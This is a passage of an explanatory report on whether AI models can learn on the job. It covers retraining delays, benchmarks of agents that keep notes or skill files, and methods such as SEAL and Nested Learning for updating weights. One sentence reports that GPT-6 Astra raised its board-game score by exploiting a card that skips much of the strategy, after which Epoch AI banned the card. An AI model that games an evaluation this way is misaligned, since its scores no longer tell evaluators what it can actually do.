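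Byrnes did not think this would work for long. He pointed out that the developer might as well fine-tune the old model on the same data, and that training a model on its own output doesn't make it smarter. Another participant gave a mathematical reason. Suppose a model with weights θ gives each possible text x the probability p_θ(x), and the developer trains new weights φ on a very large sample of the model's own writing. Training looks for the φ that makes the following error as small as possible:

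E[−log p_φ(x)] = H(p_θ) + KL(p_θ ‖ p_φ), where the average E is over texts x written by the old model

H(p_θ) is the entropy of the old model's writing, which the new weights can't affect. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's, and it is zero only when they are the same. So the best the training can do is reproduce the old model. Byrnes agreed that this was probably right when the developer samples the model's writing without adjustment. If the sampling favours the most likely words, he expected repeated rounds to make the model give those words higher and higher probabilities.

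A copy's experience includes more than its own words, however. When a copy at an accounting firm finds a payment entered twice, the bank feed and the partner's corrections both come from outside the model. As another commenter pointed out, copies that run experiments and check their results with people would be gathering new data, which is quite different from training on model output.

Byrnes also worried that a model learning from its own conclusions would sometimes draw the wrong lesson, that training would store the mistake in its weights, and that later mistakes would build on it. He thought the model would get worse in the long run. The developer therefore needs a reliable way to separate good lessons from bad ones. That is fairly easy when a program has to pass its tests, but much harder when the only sign of success is that a partner has stopped complaining.

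### Learning once and deploying many times

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt both replied to Patel's June 2025 essay along these lines. Kokotajlo described the *AI 2027* scenario, in which developers add another fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, on new data that includes more and more records of real work. This is clumsy at first, but more elegant methods replace it by the middle of 2027. On this account, no sharp line separates releasing new models from continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that if the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to an hour, the result would work just like continual learning.

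Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning can do something similar, but that today's models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He regards these as differences of degree and says AI systems are improving at both.

Greenblatt also argues that developers can tolerate inefficient learning, because the learning happens once and every copy gets the result. By his estimate, a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime, and training runs would soon reach 10^27, more than 3,000 times as many. If models learned as much from each example as the best human learners do, with a similar amount of computing, such a run would produce a vastly superhuman system almost immediately. He infers that models will either keep learning less from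 each example or need more computing to learn as much. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In June 2025, AI systems working alone on software could not match a person given three hours. He thought this was because they were bad agents or confused, not because they lacked experience in the job, though he allowed that learning might be the limit on Patel's podcast tasks. Progress since then supports him on software. The models that now complete the very large, easily checked jobs described by Redwood Research have frozen weights, so new models and better harnesses must account for most of the gain. This is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

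### How long a lesson takes to reach every copy

Retraining helps less the longer it takes. As an illustration, suppose that copies learn lessons at an even rate during a collection window of W days, and that training, testing and releasing the next model take another R days. A lesson from the first day of the window waits W days before training begins, and a lesson from the last day doesn't wait at all. On average, then, a lesson reaches all copies after

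W/2 + R days

If a developer collects lessons over a 60-day window and then takes 120 days to release a model, the average delay is 150 days, and individual lessons take between 120 and 180. With a one-day window and a half-day release process, the average delay is one day. Shortening the window alone achieves little. If the developer collected lessons every day but still took 120 days to release a model, the average delay would be 120.5 days.

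Patel (August 2026) notes that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. He argues that if models learned mainly from use, a developer that waited this long would miss four months of lessons, while a competitor could release a weaker model sooner and catch up.

Anthropic staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). On April 7 the company announced that only a limited group of partners would have the model, for defensive cybersecurity. The public release followed on June 9, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), 105 days after the first internal use. But Patel is slightly wrong to call the publicly released model the same one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes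 a new model in two versions, and the public got Fable 5, which has extra safeguards.

Those safeguards were much of the reason for the wait. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Faster training would not have removed this part of the delay, which may grow as models become more dangerous.

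Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, 84 days after the release of Fable 5. If we treat those 84 days as the collection window and the earlier 105 days as the release process, the formula gives 42 + 105 = 147 days, almost the same as the first example. The match is partly luck, because neither figure measures exactly what the formula needs. Fable 5's knowledge cutoff also suggests a lag of several months, since information from January was more than four months old when the public got the model in June.

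The Mythos case shows how long a lesson would have to wait for retraining, but it doesn't show that retraining passes on what copies learn. Anthropic lists the training data for the June models as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't mention records of work done by copies of its models, though a private dataset could include them.

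The wait for a newly trained model can be much shorter inside the company that develops it. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before staff began to use it widely. If a developer trained on its copies' experience, the copies doing its own research could get the lessons months before copies used by anyone else.

### What notes and retraining leave out

Notes and retraining suit different kinds of knowledge. A note works well for a plain fact about one firm, and the firm doesn't have to share it with anyone. Retraining is better for skills that many firms need and nobody can write down fully, if the records contain enough examples with some sign of which went well.

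Retraining can't use what the developer never sees. One commenter on the essay pointed out that businesses can't let a developer train on all their internal work, and that many individuals don't want to let it train on theirs. Another suggested writing documentation in public so that the next model learns it in training. That works for someone who runs a website or an open-source program, but not for an accountant with confidential files.

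Some lessons would also arrive too late. If half of the facts that were still true went out of date every 30 days, only about 3% would be true after a delay of 150 days, compared with 98% after one day. If the facts had a half-life of five years, 94% would still be true after 150 days. The software company in the accounting example would probably fix the tax-rounding fault long before a new model appeared. The principles of double-entry bookkeeping will last, but every copy already knows them.

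Knowledge that is both tacit and particular to one workplace is the hardest to deal with, because it doesn't fit well into a note and the developer may never see the records it came from. One commenter suggested layers of fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a general model to legal work, then to one country's law, then to one law firm and perhaps to one department. He thought this happened only to a limited degree because general models were improving so fast that it was hardly worth the trouble. The essay adds that a firm might have to retrain its own version whenever a new model came out. Goedecke also reported unreliable results from fine-tuning on customers' code, which is a reason to doubt that the last layer would work.

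Neither Patel nor his critics measure how much of most jobs consists of such knowledge. Amodei evidently thinks a model could recover most of it from old records and a few questions, at least in video editing. Patel still paid a person to tidy his transcripts, but he was using 2025 models and doesn't report giving them the file of examples that Mowshowitz recommends.

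## Do agents that keep notes improve with experience?

Patel and his critics disagree about how much a frozen model can gain from notes, but they argue mostly from examples. During 2026, several research groups tested this by giving agents with fixed weights a series of related tasks and checking whether doing the earlier ones helped with the later ones. Most of the agents improved, and in one set of games the strongest gained about as much from practice as the best human players. How much an agent gains depends heavily on what its notes contain and who writes them.

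### From one session to the next

A memory system starts from a record of what happened in a session, such as messages, commands and their results. The simplest systems keep the whole record. More often, a model reads it and writes a shorter version during or after the job. The model may then merge duplicate entries in the store and replace outdated ones. When a new task begins, the harness loads the whole store if it is small, and otherwise searches for the entries that seem closest in meaning to the task.

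Each step can introduce errors. For example, the accounting copy found double payments in its firm's bank feed at the turn of the month. The note-writing model may shorten this to "bank feed unreliable", which leaves out what goes wrong and when. If the note keeps the detail, the search may still miss it when someone asks the copy to reconcile the May statement. Even with the note in its context window, the copy may ignore it. And if the bank has since fixed the fault, a copy that trusts the old note may delete a genuine payment.

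*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes four gates that a stored lesson must pass. It has to survive in the store, the agent has to be able to reach it, the agent has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. The chance that a lesson helps is therefore a product:

P(helps) = P(kept) × P(found, if kept) × P(used, if found) × P(improves the result, if used)

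If each of these were 90%, the lesson would help only about 66% of the time. The survey also describes how notes stored outside the model can be forgotten. New training can't overwrite them, but as the store grows, an old entry can rank so low in search results that no copy sees it again.

ChatGPT's memory shows how a widely used product handles these steps. From April 2024, users could ask the chatbot to remember something, and the model added it to a list during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), the list missed things that users hadn't flagged, and its entries became outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The June 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user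 went there. Users can read a summary of what is stored, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. These tests measure how well ChatGPT remembers its user's details and preferences, not whether it gets better at a job with practice. Each memory also covers only one person, so it doesn't pool what copies learn from different people.

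Agents that do longer work keep other kinds of notes. A raw history is the complete record of earlier attempts, pasted into the context window. A reflection is a few lines on what worked and what to try next, which the model writes after an attempt. A playbook collects such lessons in one document, which the model edits after each task. A skill file covers one type of job and sometimes includes a program the agent can run. The value of shorter notes depends more on the judgment of whoever wrote them.

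### Comparing an agent with its memory-wiped twin

An agent may score higher on its tenth task than on its first because the tenth was easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice on the same tasks, once with its memory and once with its memory wiped before every task, so any difference between the two scores comes from experience.

Their tasks cover six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, sales forecasting and poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 trial queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent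 that has learned how the database works needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

To compare domains, the researchers express the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

For example, if a system scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. The best system in the original results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%.

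The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with several kinds of memory. Mem0 is a product that extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook, and a notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page had slightly different scores by late November 2026, so the table shows both sets.

| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain, as first published | Gain, late November 2026 | Cost of a full run |
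|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE playbook | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context beats systems built specially for memory. That holds for the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 gained about as much as full context, and slightly more in the later figures, though its total score was lower in both sets of figures. The playbook is the clearest failure, since it cost more than three times as much as full context and gained less than half as much.

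Full context probably also benefits from the test being short. Each domain has 12 to 120 tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer. Months of work would not fit in one context window.

Agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the disease studies they learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidental patterns misled them, although experts had confirmed there was something to learn. Of the kinds of memory used with Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was best at carrying lessons across a change in the environment, but it was slower to take in new information, while full context adapted quickly. These results come from models released by the spring of 2026, and the leaderboard still listed none of their successors in late November.

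### Games nobody has played before

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 20 text games, written for the benchmark, with hidden rules that a model could not have met in training. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can learn the rules only from what happens. Ten games stay identical each time, while the other ten keep their rules but change the characters, objects or layout.

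A scaled score of 100 is a perfect result or the best reference score the researchers had. The peak is a player's best score in a game, and the mean is the average over all attempts. The learning gain is the average of the last two or three attempts minus the average of the first two or three. Most of the agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model write files and run programs.

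| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, raw histories only | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
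| Average human player | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The researchers ran the no-memory baseline on Opus 5 and two weaker models, but not on Opus 5.5 or Astra. The fairest test of memory compares the two plain versions of Opus 5, which differ only in whether the model sees its earlier attempts. Memory raised the mean score by almost 12 points. OpenCode added about 6 more, but some of that gain comes from letting the model run calculations and check its plans, which would help even without memory.

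The agents compare well with people. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the best-player row combines the top performer from each game. Opus 5.5 had a higher mean than this composite and a slightly larger learning gain, but its peak was about four points lower. The average student was far behind. However, the agents could use code and the students could not, which matters in a game that rewards calculation. In Model Auditor, where players work out the rules of a hidden machine, Opus 5 wrote a program to find the coefficients and then checked that no other solution fitted. Two of the best human players had almost stopped running tests by the fourth attempt.

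People did better than agents in games that reward trying something new, such as GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems. In the games that repeat exactly, consecutive attempts by the top three human players had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, the people set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, while the agents did so 22% of the time. The agent figures come from Opus 5 with six simpler kinds of memory, so the strongest harnesses may do better.

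Models also differ in whether they record a rule or only something that happened to work. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes, and the menu changes each time. GPT-5 Mini wrote a note to always serve the dish in the same position on the menu. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested other features of the food. When the researchers changed the surface details between attempts, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5.

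### When a summary is worse than the record

GemForge also shows how a summary can go wrong. In one run, Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. The agent tried only one fusion of higher-value gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth attempt told it never to fuse gems of the second or third tier, which ruled out many combinations it had never tried, including at least one that would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over the five attempts.

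The record showed that one combination had failed, but the summary turned this into a general rule. The agent then had no reason to test the rule, and the instructions left out how little evidence supported it.

In principle, a summary can never be more useful than the record it came from. Let h be the full record, f(h) a summary of it, and V(x) the best expected score that a perfect reader could reach with x. A perfect reader who has h can always write f(h) for itself, so

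V(h) ≥ V(f(h))

Models get worse at using their context as it grows (context rot), so a good summary can still beat a long record. Results in Learn2Play Bench are mixed. With Kimi K3, raw histories did better than the four kinds of written lessons on peak score and learning gain. With Opus 5, EvoTest reached a peak score of 66.1 and written reflections 64.8, compared with 60.9 for raw histories. Averaged over three models, raw histories had the best mean score and learning gain, while reflections had the best peak score.

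Keeping the record doesn't always prevent the mistake. In OpenCode, where earlier attempts stayed available, Opus 5 also concluded from a failed fusion that it should never combine third-tier gems, and it settled on a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. Li and colleagues say the EvoTest case does not prove that summarising caused the difference in average scores. They suggest linking each rule to the attempts behind it, so that an agent can check the evidence when something unexpected happens.

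Another problem with repeated rewriting is that models tend to remove exactly the knowledge they did not already have. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) found this in models that revised skill files without outside feedback, and later revisions rarely restored what was lost. A model tidying the accounting firm's notes might delete the unusual line about double payments and keep bookkeeping advice that every copy knows from training. In another test, agents received the original files with the parts new to the model marked, and were asked to pay attention to those parts. The pass rate rose by 4.8 points on average, and all six agents tested improved.

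### Longer games and longer jobs

Five or ten attempts at a short game give an agent little practice. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a wilderness board game that takes an experienced player two to four hours per session. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. An agent plays ten times, keeping notes, and its result is the higher of its last two scores, out of 21 objectives. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score the same model gets when it can play only twice and must do its best from the start.

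In July 2026 these learning scores were close to zero or negative, so eight practice games did not help the models tested. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI found that leading models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the top players. The human baseline came from 13 people who could each play for up to 60 hours, and the best reached all 21 objectives. Astra's score initially jumped because it exploited a card that lets a player skip much of the strategy. The best human player had used the same trick, and Epoch AI has since banned the card.

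The rules and the number of practice games stayed about the same while the models improved, which suggests that better models take better notes and use them better. An outside audit in July had found that agents failed to correct contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI refused to force the agents to reorganise their notes because it considers reorganising them part of the ability it wants to measure.

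Epoch AI also let models play 18 games, but found little benefit over ten and dropped these runs in September. Opus 5.5 later produced the largest learning score, so newer models might have benefited more from the extra games. Still, this is some evidence that learning from notes levels off early, at least when a single agent has to manage its own notes.

The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and the agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one task, the agent maintains an older version of an open-source processor. It first lists which bug fixes in newer versions matter to the team's chips, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts and tests the fixes, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers.

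Claude Code with Opus 5 did best. It passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. Its progress through the 120 tasks looked like this:

| Level | Tasks passed | Share of those that reached the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 28 | 70% |

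It is hard to tell from these scores how much the agents learned from experience, because the exam's developers did not run a version in which the agent lost its memory between tasks. The grading is also strict, since an agent must meet every requirement to pass a level, and a level has about 27 on average. An agent with a 97.5% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would still fail about half the levels. The low scores show that agents often fail long professional jobs, but not that they failed to learn from earlier levels.

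The exam does show that the harness matters. Six models ran in two agent programs, and on average they passed 28% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from how each program manages tools, context and notes.

### Passing lessons between copies

Most of these tests follow one agent through its own experience. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead tested pooling, with a shared bank of lessons about problems that involve images, such as charts, documents and diagrams. A system first worked through 1,000 questions and added lessons to the bank. The researchers then froze the bank and gave the system 4,538 new questions, with one attempt at each.

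Two small models, each with two billion weights, maintain the memory bank. One refines the lessons and their accompanying images. The other arranges the lessons in a tree, with individual cases at the bottom and general rules higher up, and selects a rule, an example or nothing for each new question. Across four combinations of model and harness, the bank raised average scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with no memory.

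Lessons also carried over to other systems. A bank of lessons built by one model raised another model's average score by 3.2 points, and moving the bank to a different harness raised the score by 4.2. When a second harness added lessons from another 1,000 questions, the system that had built the bank improved by 2.1 or 3.2 points, depending on which harness went first. A developer with many copies would like to share lessons like this on a larger scale. The sharing in these tests required no change to the weights of the models doing the task.

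Pooling lessons sometimes lowered scores. Codex was the better of the two harnesses at reading documents, and its score on a document test fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after the weaker harness added its lessons. The weaker harness rose from 52.3 to 65.9 after Codex contributed. On visual mathematics, the other harness was stronger, and it lost a few points. This suggests that whoever runs a shared bank of lessons has to judge which contributors to trust on each subject.

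How the notes are organised also matters. The system's document score was 57.1 with no memory, 52.2 with lessons from the same questions in a plain list, and 67.3 with those lessons in the tree. A developer who simply collected the notes of 1,000 copies in one file could therefore make results worse.

### Skill files by people and by models

A skill file is probably the simplest way to give the same lesson to many copies. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skill files and tested how much such files help on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 combinations of model and harness. People with experience in the field wrote the tested files for a whole class of problems, and the files could not contain the answer to the specific task. The agents had to find the right file themselves.

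Files written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one harness, the model MiniMax M3 passed 53.0% with the files, slightly more than the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software (11.6). The researchers attribute this to models having already seen a great deal of programming material in training. The overall gain would probably be smaller in everyday work, because the researchers rejected tasks where the files made no measurable difference.

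In another test, three agents wrote their own skill files and then solved the tasks with those files alone. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no files. Sometimes the agent never found the file it had written, and sometimes the file contained errors stated as fact. Writing it also took effort away from the task. But the agents wrote these files before trying the tasks, so they had no experience to record and could only write down what the model already knew, which another copy would know too.

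Results look different when a system can improve its files. *Skill∞* (2026) reports an automatic method that begins with a generic file and builds up instructions for each kind of task. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, the pass rates on SkillsBench were:

| Skill files | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model itself | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

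Files written by people were still better in three of the eight fields, but by October 2026 an automatic system could write instructions that were, on average, as useful as an expert's. For a large population of copies, this matters more than the score, because experts will never write a file for every small task in every workplace.

### What text carries well

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much agents learn from seeing a problem's answer with how much they learn from seeing the method. An agent tried a mathematical computation, received either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and then tried the same computation on a new input. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 tasks after the full explanation and 6% after the answer alone, while GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%. All seven models did better with the full explanation, by 32 to 90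 percentage points.

This suggests that a copy should leave the next one a procedure, preferably as a program. If a copy at an accounting firm has worked out how to correct the sales tax fault, a script that fixes it would help the other 399 firms much more than a folder of corrected invoices. The test of transfer was fairly easy, though, because the new problem had the same structure as the old one and the agent could often reuse the code.

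Cheng and colleagues had less success with a skill that is harder to write down. In a puzzle game, an agent has up to 20 questions to uncover the story behind a strange event. It plays seven puzzles in a row and keeps the full solutions to earlier ones, along with examples of good questioning. It also gets the opening of a model dialogue for the current puzzle as a hint, which gets shorter each time until the last puzzle has none. The researchers compared the agent's score on the last puzzle with its score when it had no earlier experience.

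Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points out of 100. The other four models changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, which could be chance. Every model had done far better while it still had hints, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored about 86 on the first puzzle but 37 on the last. Agents repeated guesses that the game had already rejected, or stopped once they had found one plausible twist. They evidently didn't learn how to ask good questions from six solved puzzles. However, the test had no human players, and a person might not improve much after six puzzles either. These models are also older than the ones that learned well in the board game.

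The results suggest that text is good at passing on facts that nobody could guess, such as which columns hold prices in cents. It also works well for rules that hold in new cases and procedures that the next copy can run. It works less well when the lesson depends on judging what to try next, or when the writer doesn't know why something worked. The menu-position note in Poisoner was easy to follow, but its writer didn't know why it worked, and it was useless as soon as the menu changed.

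### Back to the saxophone

The tests show that Patel's saxophone argument doesn't hold for many skills that consist of rules and procedures, even when the model could not have learned them in training. Opus 5.5 had never seen the hidden rules in Learn2Play, but after a few attempts it played about as well as the best students. An agent with a good skill file can do jobs it would otherwise fail. So the claim that frozen copies stay beginners is too strong for much office work.

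But the tests mostly leave out the skills that Patel had in mind. Benchmark designers need a way to score results and have to know what there is to learn, so they choose tasks whose lessons can be put into words. Experience helped least in the puzzle game, which comes closest to testing a skill that takes practice. None of the tests checks whether an agent learns an editor's taste or follows an agent and a human trainee through six months in the same job. People had up to 60 hours with the board game, which is still less than two weeks of full-time work.

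The saxophone argument also assumes that each student is no better than the last. Successive copies of one model do have a fixed limit, and the 18-game runs hint that agents may reach it quickly. But new models raise the limit. Leading models learned nothing from practice at the board game in July 2026 but learned a fair amount by October, using the same kind of notes.

There is less evidence on pooling lessons across many copies than on single agents. The shared bank of lessons in EpiCon added a few points after 1,000 questions and a few more after another 1,000, with fairly small models of 27 and 31 billion weights. A million copies would produce far more lessons, but the tests give no reason to expect the gains to grow in proportion, since lessons repeat one another and poor ones can make a strong system worse.

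## Can a model in use learn in its weights?

The agents in the last section improved by changing their notes while their weights stayed fixed. Skills that nobody can write down would have to go into the weights, and researchers know several ways to put new material there. On small models, most of these methods teach the model something, but it usually loses something else. Two studies from July 2026 show in some detail what it keeps and loses.

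### Training on the text itself

Plain fine-tuning gives the model a piece of text, such as a partner's instruction about a client's expenses, and has it predict each token from the ones before. A procedure called gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would have made the correct token more likely, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Repeating this many times makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

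L(θ) = −E[Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})]

Here x is a prompt, y is the text that should follow it, and E is the average over the training examples. The loss measures only how well the model reproduces the text, so a model can have a nearly perfect loss without being able to use the information in the text.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of seven billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing the passages again. It answered 33.5% correctly, up from 32.7% before the training. The same model answered well when the passages were in its context window.

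Fine-tuning on new facts also has side effects. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training a model on new individuals quickly corrupted what it had stored about others, and that the model became overconfident about individuals it had not been trained on. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, describe what they call priming, where a newly learned fact turns up in unrelated answers. Hou and colleagues cover a benchmark in which training on one task after another also weakened a model's safety training and ability to follow instructions.

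### Teachers and rewards

Self-distillation makes use of how well models learn from their context windows. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the new information in its context window, while another copy, the student, does not. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities for each next token match the teacher's, so the student behaves as if it had the information in its context window too.

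The teacher and student can be compared on text from either one, but text from the student usually works better. Hou and colleagues note that training on outside text tends to pull a model far from its original behaviour, which makes it forget more, while training on its own output changes it less.

Reinforcement learning needs a score instead of a teacher. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. This can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. O'Neill (2026) tried to teach a model invented facts this way in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* The model never guessed the right answers, so there was almost nothing to reward. An accounting copy could use trial and error to learn to reconcile statements faster,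 but not to learn which client wants its travel costs listed separately.

### Changing only some of the weights

Developers can also limit how much of the model a lesson may change. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable correction to them. For a large table of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + AB

where A and B are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With A and B each 16 numbers wide, the adapter has only 131,072, or less than 1% as many. An operator can remove the adapter and get the old model back.

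Sparse memory layers give a model a large bank of memory slots. Each input uses only a few slots, and training changes only those that the new material uses most. After a model learned new facts this way, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for an adapter and 89% for full fine-tuning. It learned just as much of the new material as it did with the other two methods. This was one of the more encouraging results on forgetting, though it concerns facts and not skills.

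### Models that write their own lessons

Students usually learn more from turning a lecture into notes than from rereading the transcript. SEAL, a system built by Zweiger and colleagues, applies this idea to fine-tuning. The model writes a "self-edit", a set of instructions for changing itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the harness. In practice, SEAL's self-edits consist of training data and settings for the training run.

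To learn a passage, SEAL works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several candidate lists of its implications.
2. For each list, the system trains a separate adapter on it.
3. Each updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system rewards the list that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists like it.

After two rounds of training with the reward step, with 50 passages in each, SEAL's accuracy rose to 47.0%. Training on lists from the same model without the reward step gave 39.7%, and lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. So the model learned to write better study material for itself, but when it had to learn 200 passages in one run, it scored 43.8%, only 2.8 points above the version without the reward step.

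Each test of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to train and evaluate a whole model. Two rounds with five candidates per passage require 500 tests, or four to six hours if they run one after another. This time would matter less in use, since a model that has learned to write good self-edits could keep writing them without the tests. But when the model learned passages one at a time, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined.

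SEAL also did well on abstract puzzles, where the self-edit chose how to vary a few worked examples and how long to train on them. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 0% for a model that only saw the examples in its context window. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked them because the small model could solve them with the best training settings.

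### Layers that learn at different speeds

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it reads. After each stretch of a long input, the model trains briefly on that stretch, which helps it with the rest. The usual aim is to handle long inputs with less computation. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classes such updates as short-term memory because they develop within one session. If the system resets the weights afterwards, the next session starts from the same weights as before, as it would with a frozen model.

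*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, tries to connect short-term and long-term memory. In an ordinary language model, the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, adapt to the context immediately but lose everything when the session ends, while the other layers never change after training. The paper replaces those fixed layers with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. For example, one block might update every 100 steps, another every 400, and the slowest every 1,600. Fast blocks learn new material, and some of it passes into slower blocks, which keep it longer. The paper calls this a continuum memory system, and its example architecture is called Hope.

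In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add a phase in which the model takes in no new input. The system first unlocks unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. The model then "dreams" by writing practice texts for itself. As in SEAL, the system trains an isolated copy on each text and rewards texts that improve the copy's performance.

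On SEAL's passage test, the full system scored 48.9%, while SEAL scored 46.7% in the same experiment. Without dreaming, the system scored 35.7%, so most of the gain came from the model writing its own training data. On the puzzles, the system succeeded in 80% of attempts, which would be only three more successes than SEAL in 40 attempts.

The system's retention results are more interesting. Models read material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pre-training data, one after the other, and then translated from each. An ordinary model relying on its context window did much worse than after studying only one language. Hope with three stages of consolidation nearly matched its single-language scores. Plain fine-tuning did worse than the context window on at least one of the languages.

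Hope also scored almost perfectly on a test that hides facts in up to 10 million tokens of text. At the earlier estimate that a person reads or thinks 40,000 tokens a day, that is 250 days of experience. But finding and combining hidden facts is much easier than learning a job. Nobody has shown that Hope's slow blocks can build up professional judgment over 250 days. The follow-up *Proteus* (2026) makes a version of Hope work better on long inputs, but its test models have only 760 million and 1.3 billion weights.

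### Measuring what a model loses

To compare methods like these, researchers train a model on several tasks in turn and retest it on all of them. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on task k just after training on task i, and there are K tasks, then

backward transfer = [Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R(K, k) − R(k, k))] / (K − 1)

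Suppose a model learns bookkeeping, then payroll, then tax. It scores 80 on bookkeeping just after that training, but 60 at the end. Its payroll score falls from 70 to 65. The tax score plays no part, because no training came after it. Backward transfer is

[(60 − 80) + (65 − 70)] / 2 = −12.5

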